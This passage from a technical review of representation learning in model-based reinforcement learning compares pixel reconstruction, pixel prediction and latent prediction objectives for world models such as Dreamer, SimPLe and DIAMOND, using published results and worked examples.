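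The DreamerV3 ablation is fairer on this point because it compares images against rewards and values together. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction errors or both the reward and value errors from shaping the latent states. They report the results as learning curves and conclude that performance depends mostly on the reconstruction loss. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports the same ablation, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

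Another group, Hauri and Zenke (2026), saw a similar drop when they removed the reconstruction loss in *Dreamer-CDP*. Their agent scored 3.2% on Crafter, a lightweight game similar to Minecraft, against 14.5% in DreamerV3's published results. They then recovered the lost performance with a form of latent prediction. The reconstruction loss clearly does something Dreamer needs, but these results don't show that only pixels can do it.

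### Predicting observations as the only source of learning

The ablations remove prediction from an agent that relies on it. Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite test in *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, where an agent learned its latent state from prediction alone. Their tasks required the agent to remember earlier observations because the current one wasn't enough.

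Their method trains two networks together. One condenses the history of observations and actions into a summary, and the other uses this summary and a series of future actions to predict the observations that will follow. The researchers then freeze the summary network and train a policy on its output with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The two phases alternate, and the reinforcement learning loss never updates the summary network. Their end-to-end agent also uses PPO, but there the loss trains the whole network.

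In one memory task, the agent has to recall the suit of a card it saw k steps ago. Transformer summary networks learned to predict whether a guess would be right even for k = 64, while older recurrent networks struggled beyond k = 10. Across the memory tasks, networks that predicted badly never supported a good policy. Kwon and colleagues similarly argue that the end-to-end agent learns slowly because, until its summary is useful, it wastes the experience it collects for improving the policy.

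Accurate prediction was not always enough, though. For a hard version of Minesweeper, they trained the summary network on games played by a hand-designed policy with an average return of 0.1186, then froze the network and trained PPO on its output. The result depended strongly on how many episodes PPO used per update. With a good latent state, the difficulty was in learning the policy rather than in memory.

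Kwon and colleagues made the clearest comparison with end-to-end learning, using four simulated walking and running bodies. They removed all speeds from the observations and added noise to the rest. With 30 episodes per update, the agent that learned its summary by prediction did better than the end-to-end agent. With 200, the end-to-end agent reached roughly the same performance, but more slowly. Prediction therefore mostly improved data efficiency, which was also the original argument for Dreamer.

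This study supports the idea that observations teach an encoder more quickly than rewards do. Its results are less informative about images, because the observations were symbols or short lists of numbers, and most of them mattered for the task. In the memory and board games, the observations also included the reward, so the network that predicted observations was predicting rewards too.

### Tasks that nobody has specified yet

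State abstraction removes irrelevant information, and what is irrelevant depends on the task. The levels of abstraction that Li, Walsh and Littman describe all compare states by their rewards, values or best actions, which depend on the reward function. If the reward function changes, two states that were safe to merge may no longer be.

If an encoder maps two different images to the same latent state, an agent that uses it can't tell them apart, even in a task that rewards one and not the other. Such a task can always be invented, so only an encoder that gives every image its own latent state is safe for every possible task. Allen and colleagues count this same property against reconstruction.

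The literal argument is too strong, because almost all of those possible tasks are absurd, such as one that rewards a robot for the exact shade of one pixel. The practical version is that nobody can list in advance everything a household robot will have to notice, and an encoder trained on the first task may have discarded what the second one needs. Zhang and colleagues expect this of their own reward-based method when a robot moves on from walking to handling objects.

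Hafner and colleagues make a similar suggestion to explain why DreamerV2 improved on 15 games when they cut off the reward signal. They write that latent states that aren't tied to the rewards seen so far may generalise better to new situations. The evidence is indirect, because they trained and tested a separate agent on each game. A direct test would train an encoder without rewards and then measure how quickly an agent learns several new tasks with it.

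Pixel targets matter most for learning from video. Recordings of people cooking or playing games contain no rewards and usually no record of the actions, but every frame can serve as a target. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent built to use such data. Its world model learns mostly from unlabelled videos and needs only a small amount of data with actions to learn what the actions do. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning from recorded play without practising in the game itself.

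The possibility of future tasks is a good argument against training an encoder on rewards alone, but a weaker one against objectives that need neither rewards nor pixel targets. The loss of Allen and colleagues uses only images and actions, and latent prediction can also run on data without rewards. These methods may keep everything a future task needs, as long as the agent can influence or predict it.

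### Who still trains on pixels

Dreamer 4 replaces the single loss of earlier versions with separate training stages. First, a network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them. Then a second network learns to predict how the compressed frames change. Pixel reconstruction therefore determines what the compressed frames contain, but prediction takes place in the smaller space.

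In robotics, one reason for using pixels is that the simulator often has to supply images to the policy it trains, which has little to do with representation learning. Many robots now run vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most methods that improve these policies inside a world model therefore generate future images.

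Training with a world model that predicts pixels takes a lot of computation. VLA-MBPO, one such method, needed 30 hours on four data-centre graphics cards to train its world model and policy, and then succeeded in 64.4% of trials on a set of long manipulation tasks. Tang and colleagues' method predicts latent states instead, leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains a small additional policy to correct its movements. It reached 71.2% after 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards and another 1.5 hours on one. The two methods also differ in how much of the policy they train, so the whole gap can't be attributed to predicting pixels.

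Even so, Tang and colleagues kept an image decoder. It reconstructs the camera views from the model's predicted future latent states, so its loss is a form of pixel prediction. They include it to make the latent states retain visual information. A separate regularisation term prevents collapse, and they don't train the policy on the decoder's blurry pictures. When they fed the decoded images back to the pretrained network to get new movements, the robot did worse.

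A decoder also lets researchers inspect what a world model predicts. Tang and colleagues trained three versions of their model and compared the decoded images with the real ones after 100 predicted steps. The version with the most accurate images produced the best policy, with a success rate of 71.2%, and the version with the least accurate images produced the worst, with 61.4%. All three used the image loss, so this comparison can't show what the loss contributes.

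### When most of the image is irrelevant

Dreamer's image reconstruction loss assumes that images mostly show things that matter for the task, as Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) state in *Make the Pertinent Salient*. When this holds, a network that can redraw an image has probably kept what the agent needs. If irrelevant things dominate, the same loss fills the latent state with them. The transition model then has to predict passing cars as well as the robot's arm, and the information that matters for reward becomes harder to pick out.

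Squared error weights an object by its size and contrast, regardless of its importance. DreamerV2 matched or beat the agents it was compared with on most Atari games but did poorly on Video Pinball, even though the game's picture is simple. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the ball takes up only one of the 4,096 pixels in each image DreamerV2 receives. Missing it hardly affects the loss. A moving background that fills half the frame would account for 2,048 of those pixels, and the loss would push the encoder to model it first.

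Kim, Lanier and colleagues keep pixel reconstruction. They argue that many methods without it need a great deal of data to learn what is relevant, especially when rewards are rare, and tend to miss small objects. Their agent, Segmentation Dreamer, changes only the target. The decoder reconstructs a masked image in which everything is blacked out except the robot and the objects it has to handle. The agent still receives the full image, so it needs no mask after training. With exact masks from the simulator, it learned as well in front of distracting backgrounds as an agent trained without distractions.

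The mask works because a person has already decided which parts of the image matter. The researchers note that this may be impossible in domains such as Atari, where it is hard to say in advance which parts of the screen are relevant. Masking also gives up the argument that reconstruction preserves information for future tasks. If the decoder is never trained to reconstruct the cup on the table, the encoder isn't trained to retain information about it.

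## Whether reproducing images forces a latent state to keep everything

Allen and colleagues write that under a pixel objective, whether reconstruction or prediction, the latent state "must effectively throw away no information". This is true if the decoder reproduces every current image perfectly, because the encoder must then give each image its own latent state. In practice, decoders make errors and latent states have limited capacity, and both affect what an encoder can discard. The choice between pixel reconstruction and pixel prediction also affects this, because they have different targets.

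### What the decoder's weights can store

The one-to-one argument counts images, and the number of pixels in each image doesn't matter. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, express the requirement as a bound on I, the information that the latent state carries about the image:

H − D ≤ I

H is the entropy of the images, roughly the average number of bits needed to identify one of them. D is the distortion, the average of −log p(x ∣ z) under the decoder. If the decoder perfectly reconstructs images whose pixels take discrete values, D is 0, so the latent state must carry at least H bits of information about them.

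H can be small even when images are large. In the 6 by 6 grid, a noiseless camera could produce only 36 different images, so a perfect copy would need no more than the 5.2 bits needed to encode the agent's position. If every image also showed the same brick wall, with thousands of differently coloured pixels, the decoder could store the wall in its weights and the latent state would need no bits for it. In such a world, perfect reconstruction and a good state abstraction keep the same information.

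Wallpaper is therefore a problem only if it varies. Eight equally common patterns add 3 bits to what a perfect copy requires. Noise that made every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame flicker at random between two brightness levels would add 7,056 bits.

Alemi and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 black or white pixels. Their best model gives an upper bound of about 80 nats (116 bits) on the entropy per image. About 22 of those nats come from the random rounding that turned grey pixels into black or white ones. A perfect copy has to include the results of that rounding, although they are useless for recognising the digit.

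### What a small latent state keeps

If the latent state can't hold everything, the loss determines what it keeps. Squared error favours whatever varies most, as a small example shows.

Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers with mean 0: a task variable with variance 1, which is all the agent needs, and a distractor with variance 9. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the latent state is a single number. If the latent state holds the distractor, the decoder reproduces it exactly and can only output the average for the task variable, so the expected squared error is 1. If it holds the task variable, the error is 9. A mixture of the two can't bring the error below 1, because the variance it explains is a weighted average of 1 and 9. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore keeps the distractor and discards the task variable.

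In this case the latent state discards the half of the image that matters for the task. The problem is milder in real agents, whose latent states contain hundreds of numbers, but it becomes serious when the irrelevant part of the image is complex enough to fill the latent state.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) considers models that must generate an image with tens of thousands of pixels from a compact state. Modelling the background uses up capacity and makes the few regions that affect the controller less accurate, so the paper gives errors in those regions more weight. In the two-variable example, any weight above 9 on the task variable would make reconstruction keep it. This method requires knowing beforehand which pixels the controller responds to.

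*TaskSense* (2026) filters the image with a learned attention map before encoding it, and the decoder doesn't have to reproduce what the filter removes. A filter that blocked everything would make reconstruction trivial, so the method also trains the network to infer which action the agent took. This helps direct attention to the parts of the image that matter for control.

### Objects too small for the loss to notice

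Something that matters a lot for the task may take up very little of the image. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame, or 0.06%. If the ball is white on a black background and brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving the ball out adds 4 to the summed squared error. An error of 0.024 in every pixel, about 6 of the 255 grey levels, adds the same amount, though a person would barely notice it.

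Drawing the ball in the wrong place is even worse, because it adds 4 to the loss for the missing ball and another 4 for the false one. So a decoder that can't tell where the ball is gets a lower loss by leaving it out or drawing a faint smear. But the agent can hardly play Pong without knowing where the ball is. Hafner and colleagues suspected that the same problem caused DreamerV2's poor results on Video Pinball.

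*IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of how well video models understand physics, includes an example from Cosmos, a much larger model. In one clip, a ball disappeared from Cosmos's reconstruction after a few frames, though it was still visible in the input. The researchers suggest that the ball was too small but call this speculative. The clip also differed from the model's training data and had a greatly reduced frame rate.

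The evidence from games is more systematic. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) gave world models real Atari frames and a recorded series of actions, and had them generate the next 60 steps. A separate detector identified rewards and episode endings in the generated frames, and the resulting predicted return was compared with the true one. They then replaced some generated frames with real ones and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared.

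| Steps replaced with real frames | Median share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Steps around a reward or the end of an episode | 70% |
| The same number of random steps | 17% |
| The same number of steps with the largest squared error | 15% |

These medians cover 44 game-model pairs. The models drew the frames around rewards and endings about as accurately as other frames, so a low pixel error didn't mean that they had drawn the important part.

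Some of the problem comes from squared error rather than from using pixels as the target. When a model is unsure whether an event will happen, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of the frames with and without it, and the event may be unrecognizable in that blur. Liu and Tang tested this by replacing a model trained with squared error with a diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame, and training both on the same data. The share of reward events that the detector could find at the right step rose from 9% to 94% in the game Freeway, but only from 6% to 36% in Seaquest.

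### Decoders that ignore the latent state

A decoder trained with squared error produces every pixel from the latent state alone. An autoregressive decoder generates pixels one at a time, and each depends on the latent state and on the pixels already generated. It can learn what images generally look like and generate a convincing one without using the latent state.

Alemi and colleagues show that the usual training loss may not force a latent state to keep information about the image. The loss is D + R, where D is the distortion and R is the rate, a KL term like the one in Dreamer's loss. The rate is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution over latent states and a distribution chosen without using the image. With ideal networks, the lowest possible value of D + R is H, the entropy of the images, and the model can reach it with any rate between 0 and H. A latent state that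 contains nothing about the image and one that contains all of it can therefore have the same loss.

They confirmed this with artificial data in which each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about a hidden binary variable. Standard training matched the data almost perfectly, but the latent state had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to target a rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999, and its latent states formed two clusters that closely matched the hidden values.

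On MNIST, they trained a model with a strong autoregressive decoder and varied β, the weight on the rate.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input; an 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | Same kind of digit and stroke width, different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | Same digit in the same style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | Almost every pixel correct |

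The row for β = 1.0 shows most clearly that a pixel objective doesn't have to preserve everything. The latent state kept the digit and discarded most of the rest, and the decoder filled in plausible details. But a slightly larger β left the latent state empty. Alemi and colleagues recommend a β below 1 to stop strong decoders from ignoring the latent state, but a lower β also moves the model back towards copying pixels.

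The model kept the digit's identity because that information helps it draw the digit. The loss does not select information for its usefulness in making decisions. A strong decoder may reduce the detail in the latent state, but the detail that remains may not be what an agent needs.

### Why pixel prediction can discard independent noise

When the decoder predicts the next image instead of reconstructing the current one, storing independent noise in the latent state no longer helps. This follows from the definition of a Block MDP.

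Let s be the hidden state that produced image x. The next hidden state s′ depends only on s and the action a, with probability T(s′ ∣ s, a). The next image depends only on s′, with probability q(x′ ∣ s′). Therefore

P(x′ ∣ x, a) = Σ q(x′ ∣ s′) T(s′ ∣ s, a),

where the sum runs over all hidden states s′. The right side contains s but not x. A sharp photograph and a grainy photograph of the same kitchen imply the same probabilities for the next photograph, so an encoder that maps both to "kitchen" loses nothing that would help a model predict.

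If a video has no recorded actions, the way the person or agent in it chooses actions must also not depend on the noise, because those actions affect the next frame. If a driver brakes whenever sunlight glares on the lens, the glare in one frame helps predict the next. Misra and colleagues prove that the result holds for frames any number of steps ahead if the actions in the video depend only on the hidden state.

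Training an encoder to predict the next frame allows it to discard the noise in the current frame but doesn't force it to. Even the best model can't predict the next frame's noise, so the minimum loss is above zero. Any encoder that keeps the hidden state can reach this minimum, even if it also stores the current frame's noise. Removing that noise requires another constraint, such as a limit on the number of latent states.

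Suppose the task variable in the two-variable example has an autocorrelation of 0.9, so that its next value is 0.9 times the present one plus fresh randomness. Knowing the present value reduces the error in predicting the next from 1 to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The distractor is independent noise, so its next value adds an error of 9 whatever the latent state holds. The total error is 9.19 if the latent state keeps the task variable and 10 if it keeps the distractor. Pixel prediction therefore keeps the task variable, whereas pixel reconstruction kept the distractor.

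But the gap is small compared with the total error, so with limited data the useful part of the loss can be hard to detect against the unpredictable part. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) appended between 16 and 256 independent random numbers to the true state in simulated walking and running tasks. As the noise grew, agents that predicted the whole observation got worse much faster than agents that used latent prediction. However, an agent with no auxiliary objective did worse than the agents that predicted observations, even though it had no need to predict the noise. These observations were lists of numbers, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how image networks cope.

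Squared error can also miss differences that a full probability model captures. Suppose one room always leads to a grey wall and another leads to a black or a white wall with equal probability. The average next image is the same grey in both cases, so a model can minimize squared error without distinguishing the rooms. It has to distinguish them if it is trained to estimate the full distribution accurately, as in the derivation above.

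### A guarantee for learning from video

Misra and colleagues turn the derivation into a guarantee about learning from a finite number of videos. Their encoder gives each image one of S labels, where S is the number of hidden states. They train it together with a model that predicts the probabilities of a later frame from the label. They then freeze the encoder and use a standard algorithm for small decision problems to learn a policy from the labels.

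Theorem 1 in their paper assumes a Block MDP with independent noise only and makes three further assumptions.

The first is that any hidden state reachable at a given time appears in the videos at that time with at least some probability c, and that the actions that produced the videos do not depend on noise. The second is that the networks are flexible enough to represent the correct predictions.

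The third requires the distributions of later frames for any two hidden states to differ by at least a margin m in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. This holds if, for every pair of hidden states, the videos show a third state that can be reached from one but not the other, as in almost all navigation tasks.

The margin can be zero even when two states require different actions. In one of the paper's constructions, the current state is 0 or 1, and the next state is good if the action matches it and bad otherwise. If the agent in the video chooses each action with equal probability, both states lead to the good state half the time. The video then provides no evidence that they differ, but an agent must distinguish them to choose the right action.

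Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the encoder gives an image from any hidden state the correct label with probability at least

1 − (4S³L² / (c²m)) · √( ln(|F| · |Φ| / δ) / n ).

L is the number of steps per episode, n is the number of videos, and |F| and |Φ| are the numbers of candidate prediction models and encoders. The names of the labels don't matter as long as each hidden state has its own label. With enough videos, the policy learned from the labels is as close to optimal as desired. The number of episodes the agent has to play doesn't grow with the number of candidate encoders, because the encoder is learned from the videos.

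This result shows what is possible in principle. With 36 hidden states, 12 steps per episode, c = 1/36 and the largest possible margin, the formula requires more than 10²³ videos to guarantee 90% accuracy. Real methods need far fewer videos than such worst-case bounds. More importantly, the requirement grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the encoder ends up with exactly the hidden states, the abstraction that a pixel objective should rule out on the strict reading of Allen and colleagues.

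Misra and colleagues have no matching theorem for pixel reconstruction. They leave open whether a guarantee of this kind exists.

### Why exogenous noise brings the problem back

With exogenous noise, the image also depends on a second variable ξ, such as the position of a goose, which moves by its own rule T_ξ. The distribution of the next image becomes

P(x′ ∣ x, a) = Σ q(x′ ∣ s′, ξ′) T(s′ ∣ s, a) T_ξ(ξ′ ∣ ξ),

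where the sum runs over s′ and ξ′. The present value ξ no longer drops out, so a perfect predictor has to keep both s and ξ. If the goose can be in 10 places, the 36 positions in the grid become 360 combinations. With five geese that move independently, there are 3.6 million.

A large latent state may have room for all of this. The agent can then still act well, but it may have to learn the same thing separately for different arrangements of geese. A small latent state has to leave something out. If the distractor in the two-variable example also has an autocorrelation of 0.9, keeping it reduces its prediction error from 9 to 1.71. The total error is then 2.71 for keeping the distractor and 9.19 for keeping the task variable, so pixel prediction keeps the wrong variable, as reconstruction does. Because the distractor's variance is so high, this happens whenever its autocorrelation is above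 0.3.

This outcome depends on using squared error as the loss. If the model also learned the variance of its prediction error for each variable, and both variables had an autocorrelation of 0.9, storing either one would lower its loss by the same amount, ½ ln(1/0.19), or about 0.83 nats. Full density estimation removes the advantage that the distractor gets from its larger variance, but it doesn't favour the task variable.

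Even with a full probability model, the prediction loss can be lower when the encoder stores the variable that affects more of the image, as one of Misra and colleagues' constructions shows. The agent's state and the distractor are each 0 or 1, and in the videos both flip at every step. The image contains one exact copy of each, along with some noisy bits, each of which matches either the state or the distractor 80% of the time. The encoder can store only one of the two variables. Its prediction loss then exceeds the minimum by 0.693 + 0.193 l nats, where l is the number of noisy bits that show the variable it didn't store.

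When three of ten noisy bits show the distractor, the excess loss is 1.27 if the encoder keeps the state and 2.04 if it keeps the distractor, so pixel prediction correctly favors keeping the state. When seven show the distractor, the two losses swap, and pixel prediction wrongly favors keeping the distractor. The encoder therefore keeps whichever determines more of the image.

In the same construction, Misra and colleagues also analyse an objective that trains a model to distinguish real pairs of frames from shuffled ones, much like the classification loss of Allen and colleagues. Its loss is the same for the useful encoder and the useless one, however many bits show the distractor. Here an objective that accounts for the whole image does better than one that doesn't model pixels, as long as the agent's state affects most of the image. But the construction leaves out actions, and Allen and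 colleagues also train their encoder to predict actions, which would favour the agent's state.

Dreamer's loss can also favour storing irrelevant detail. Its KL term discourages storing grain, but a steadily moving goose adds little to that term after the first frame, and the image term favours storing it. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) found a pattern consistent with this in DreamerV3. When complex but predictable distractions filled the background, the reconstructions blurred the agent's own body or replaced it with background. Unpredictable distractions caused less trouble.

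No objective can solve the problem in general without recorded actions. Misra and colleagues prove that with exogenous noise, a compact encoder trained only on video can fail no matter how much video there is, because the video doesn't show which moving things the agent controls.

### Where pixel prediction fits among the abstractions

Ni and colleagues give a way to compare these requirements with the levels of state abstraction. They define three kinds of encoder by what one must be able to work out from the latent state.

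An observation-predictive encoder gives the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation for every action. A self-predictive encoder gives the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state, the same requirement as model-irrelevance or bisimulation. The third kind only has to give the optimal action values. Ni and colleagues prove that every observation-predictive encoder is also self-predictive, and that every self-predictive encoder also gives the optimal action values. The reverse isn't true in general. The result also covers tasks in which the agent has to remember earlier observations.

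Suppose each of the 30 cells in the first section's two hallways looks different. An encoder must distinguish all 30 to predict the next image, because the agent's sideways position affects what it sees next. A self-predictive encoder needs only 10 latent states, as before, and an encoder that keeps only the optimal action values needs 5.

Pixel reconstruction is an even stricter requirement when the current observation contains everything relevant. Ni and colleagues show that an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction then meets all the other conditions, since it has lost no information. When the agent needs history, reconstruction no longer guarantees those conditions, because a latent state can reproduce a still image of the swinging pole without containing the pole's speed.

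The hierarchy shows how much each kind of encoder may discard, and an encoder that keeps everything satisfies all three definitions. The hierarchy therefore supports a moderate version of Allen and colleagues' claim. An encoder for pixel prediction can discard less than one that only has to support decisions, because it must keep everything that affects future images, but it can still discard most of the image when the noise is independent.

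Latent prediction allows more abstraction, but used alone it can make the latent state collapse. Ni and colleagues prove that combining latent prediction with a loss that learns the optimal action values is enough to reach the self-predictive level of abstraction. The agent doesn't need a separate reward model, because the expected reward equals the current action's value minus the expected discounted value of the best next action.

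Predicting observations requires the latent state to keep more than predicting latents does, but it can still make learning easier. On 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards and clean observations, Ni and colleagues found that agents learned faster with observation prediction than with latent prediction, and that agents with either objective did better than an agent with neither. They suggest latent prediction for noisy or distracting tasks and observation prediction when rewards are rare.

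### When reconstruction is the better choice

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives exact conditions under which one of two approaches, reconstruction or joint embedding, has the advantage. Joint embedding trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same input, with a constraint to prevent collapse. CURL uses the same idea. The result applies to learning from images and similar data, and involves no actions, rewards or time.

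In their model, each input has important and irrelevant components. The encoder is linear and has just enough outputs for the important ones. During training, each input is altered at random. If these alterations change the irrelevant components enough, the encoder learns to ignore them. α measures the strength of these changes. Assuming unlimited data, the result gives the smallest α² at which each method discards the irrelevant components.

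Suppose there is one important component of variance 1 and one irrelevant component of variance λ, and the alterations also disturb the important component slightly, with variance 0.25. Joint embedding then needs α² above 0.25 for any λ, while reconstruction needs α² above 1.25λ − 1.

| Variance of the irrelevant component (λ) | α² needed for joint embedding | α² needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
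| 0.5 | More than 0.25 | No minimum |
| 1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.25 |
| 9 | More than 0.25 | More than 10.25 |

When the irrelevant component is weak, reconstruction ignores it without any alterations, because the important component accounts for more of the error. Joint embedding still needs alterations that target the irrelevant component. When the irrelevant component is strong, reconstruction needs alterations large enough to overwhelm it, while joint embedding needs the same modest amount. With one important component, reconstruction is the better choice if the irrelevant component has the lower variance, joint embedding is better if it has the higher variance, and the two methods are equal if the variances are the same.

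More data doesn't remove these requirements. With enough labelled examples, a supervised model can learn to ignore irrelevant components whatever the alterations, but neither method here has labels.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs with increasingly severe corruption, such as blur and random noise. They trained a simple classifier on each network's output and compared its accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, which reconstructs images, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are joint-embedding methods. This fits the theory, although the methods differ in more than what they are trained to predict.

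The result carries over to reinforcement learning only in part. It explains why reconstruction can work well on plain backgrounds and badly on busy ones, and it suggests that a decoder-free method isn't necessarily better when distractions are weak. But joint embedding discards a distraction only if it differs between the two versions of the input. A random crop shifts the robot and the goose together, so it does little to train the encoder to drop the goose and keep the robot. Using two successive frames as the two versions doesn't solve this either, since a slowly moving goose looks almost the same in both.

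## What it costs to model the distribution of future images

Allen and colleagues also claim that pixel prediction in a stochastic environment requires density estimation, which is hard. The difficulty depends on how random the environment is and how the model represents that randomness.

### When one predicted image is enough

In a deterministic environment, the current state and the action determine the next image, so the distribution p(xₜ₊₁ ∣ zₜ, aₜ) puts all its probability on one image. A network that outputs that image has learned the whole distribution. Squared error works well here, and its minimum is zero.

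Atari games come close to this. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, the agent whose scores Allen and colleagues cite against pixel prediction. Its video model predicted every pixel of Pong, Freeway and Breakout correctly for up to 50 steps.

The games are deterministic, but SimPLe's model receives only the last four frames, which don't always determine what happens next. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents, but a different group arrives next, so the next group appears random to the model.

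### The blurred average

Suppose a ball hits a peg and bounces left or right with equal chance. In the next frame, either the left pixel is white (1) and the right pixel black (0), or the reverse. The table compares two predictions for this pair of pixels.

| Prediction | Squared error if the ball goes left | If it goes right | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White on the left, black on the right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
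| Both pixels grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A larger ball adds the same amounts for every pair of pixels it affects. The grey prediction has half the expected error, although no real frame looks like it. This is because the average of the possible outcomes always has the lowest expected squared error.

The best prediction is still blurred when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the ball goes left 90% of the time, the best prediction is a slightly dim ball on the left and a faint one on the right, with an expected error of 0.18, compared with 0.2 for a sharp ball on the left.

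An agent that trains inside such a model must act on frames that show two half-balls. The model must also predict the next frame from an image unlike any in its training data, so its errors can grow from step to step.

Predicting a probability for each pixel value, as SimPLe's network does, avoids the grey average but doesn't capture how pixels depend on each other. If a ball is equally likely to appear at either of two pixels, a network that gives each pixel a 50% chance of being white is correct about each one. But if it samples the pixels independently, it shows one ball half the time, two balls a quarter of the time and no ball a quarter of the time. Its average log loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each of the two possible one-ball images a 50% chance. Most of the difficulty of density estimation comes from modelling such dependencies among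 thousands of pixels.

### Discrete latent variables in SimPLe

A network can avoid the blur if it has an extra input that records which outcome occurred. If that input is "left", for example, the next frame is deterministic. During training, a second network can infer the input from the real next frame. In simulation there is no real next frame, so the model needs another way to choose the input.

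Kaiser and colleagues first tried a standard method in which the extra input is a set of continuous numbers, drawn from a fixed bell curve during simulation. A KL term in the loss pushes the training values toward that curve. The right weight for this term differed from game to game and was usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.00001. The training values could therefore drift far from the curve, and the network predicted badly in simulation because it received values it had not been trained on.

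They replaced the continuous numbers with 128 bits and trained a small recurrent network to predict the bits, eight at a time. Each simulated frame therefore takes 16 steps of the small network and one run of the large image network. During training, the researchers added noise to the values before rounding them to bits, and replaced some of the real input frames with the model's own predictions. They also ignored the loss from any pixel whose value the model already predicted with more than 97% confidence, because they suspected that small errors over large areas of background would otherwise outweigh details such as the ball in Pong.

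They compared seven versions of the agent on 26 games, with five runs each. The version with a deterministic model reached at least the median score in only 7 games and never came first. A deterministic model with recurrent memory reached the median in 13 games, and the stochastic model with the same training time did so in 16. Adding memory alone gave much of the stochastic model's benefit, which makes sense if much of the apparent randomness in Atari comes from history the model can't see.

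SimPLe's whole model has about 74 million parameters and takes 32 milliseconds per frame on a graphics card from 2016. The Atari emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, so the model is 80 times slower. The policy trained for 15.2 million simulated steps, which would take 5.6 days at that speed, compared with less than two hours in the emulator. Training in a model this slow only makes sense if real experience is scarce, as it is on a physical robot.

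### Stochastic latent states in Dreamer

Dreamer represents the randomness in its latent state instead of in the image. In DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues' second version, the state combines a deterministic recurrent part, which carries the memory of earlier steps, with a stochastic part, which records what is new. When the agent practises in simulation, a transition model computes probabilities for the stochastic part from the deterministic part, and each trajectory uses one sampled value. With the ball, half the trajectories would contain "left" and half "right", and none would contain the average.

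The first Dreamer used bell curves for the stochastic part of the model's state, and DreamerV2 replaced them with a set of variables that each take one of a fixed list of values. These variables can give high probability to two separate outcomes, such as left and right, without also giving it to the outcomes in between. A single bell curve can't do this because it has only one peak.

DreamerV2's world model has 20 million parameters. Because it generates no images while the policy learns, one graphics card can simulate 2,500 trajectories at once.

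Dreamer still estimates a distribution, but over a short code instead of thousands of pixels, and the training difficulty is now in the KL term. Early in training the transition model's predictions are poor, and the term would pull the encoder towards them. DreamerV2 therefore gives the transition model 80% of the term's weight and the encoder 20%. DreamerV3 adds another safeguard, unimix, which mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each categorical distribution so that no value has probability zero and the divergence can't become infinite.

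### Diffusion in DIAMOND

A short code may leave out details the policy needs. To avoid this, DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*) trains its policy on whole generated frames.

To train a diffusion model, the researchers add random noise to the real next frame, and the network learns to recover the clean frame from the noisy one, the last four frames and the actions. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. The loss is still squared error, so the network's prediction at any single step is still an average, but the repeated steps make the final image sharp.

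In the ball example, suppose the left pixel is 0.2 brighter than the right one partway through denoising. If the remaining noise has standard deviation σ, the probability that the ball is on the left is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2/σ²)).

| Remaining noise (σ) | Best guess for the left pixel | Best guess for the right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the noise is strong, a diffusion model can barely detect the differences between possible future images, so its best guess is a blur. As the noise falls, the model can use those differences to settle on one image. A model that stops after one denoising step outputs the blur because it makes its only guess when the noise is strongest.

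Each denoising step requires another run of the network. Image generators of the time used hundreds or even a thousand steps, which is far too slow for a simulator. With ten steps or fewer, an older kind of diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise, drifted quickly, and its images soon stopped resembling the game. Alonso and colleagues used a newer formulation whose network predicts the clean image when the noise is strong. Their model stayed stable over 1,000 frames of Breakout, even with one step per frame.

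*Diffusion for World Modeling* uses three denoising steps because of games such as Boxing. The agent controls the white boxer, so the model receives that boxer's actions as input and draws it sharply in one step. The black boxer's movements are unpredictable, and with one step it came out as a blur. The agent's average score in Boxing was 86.9 with three steps and 41.9 with one.

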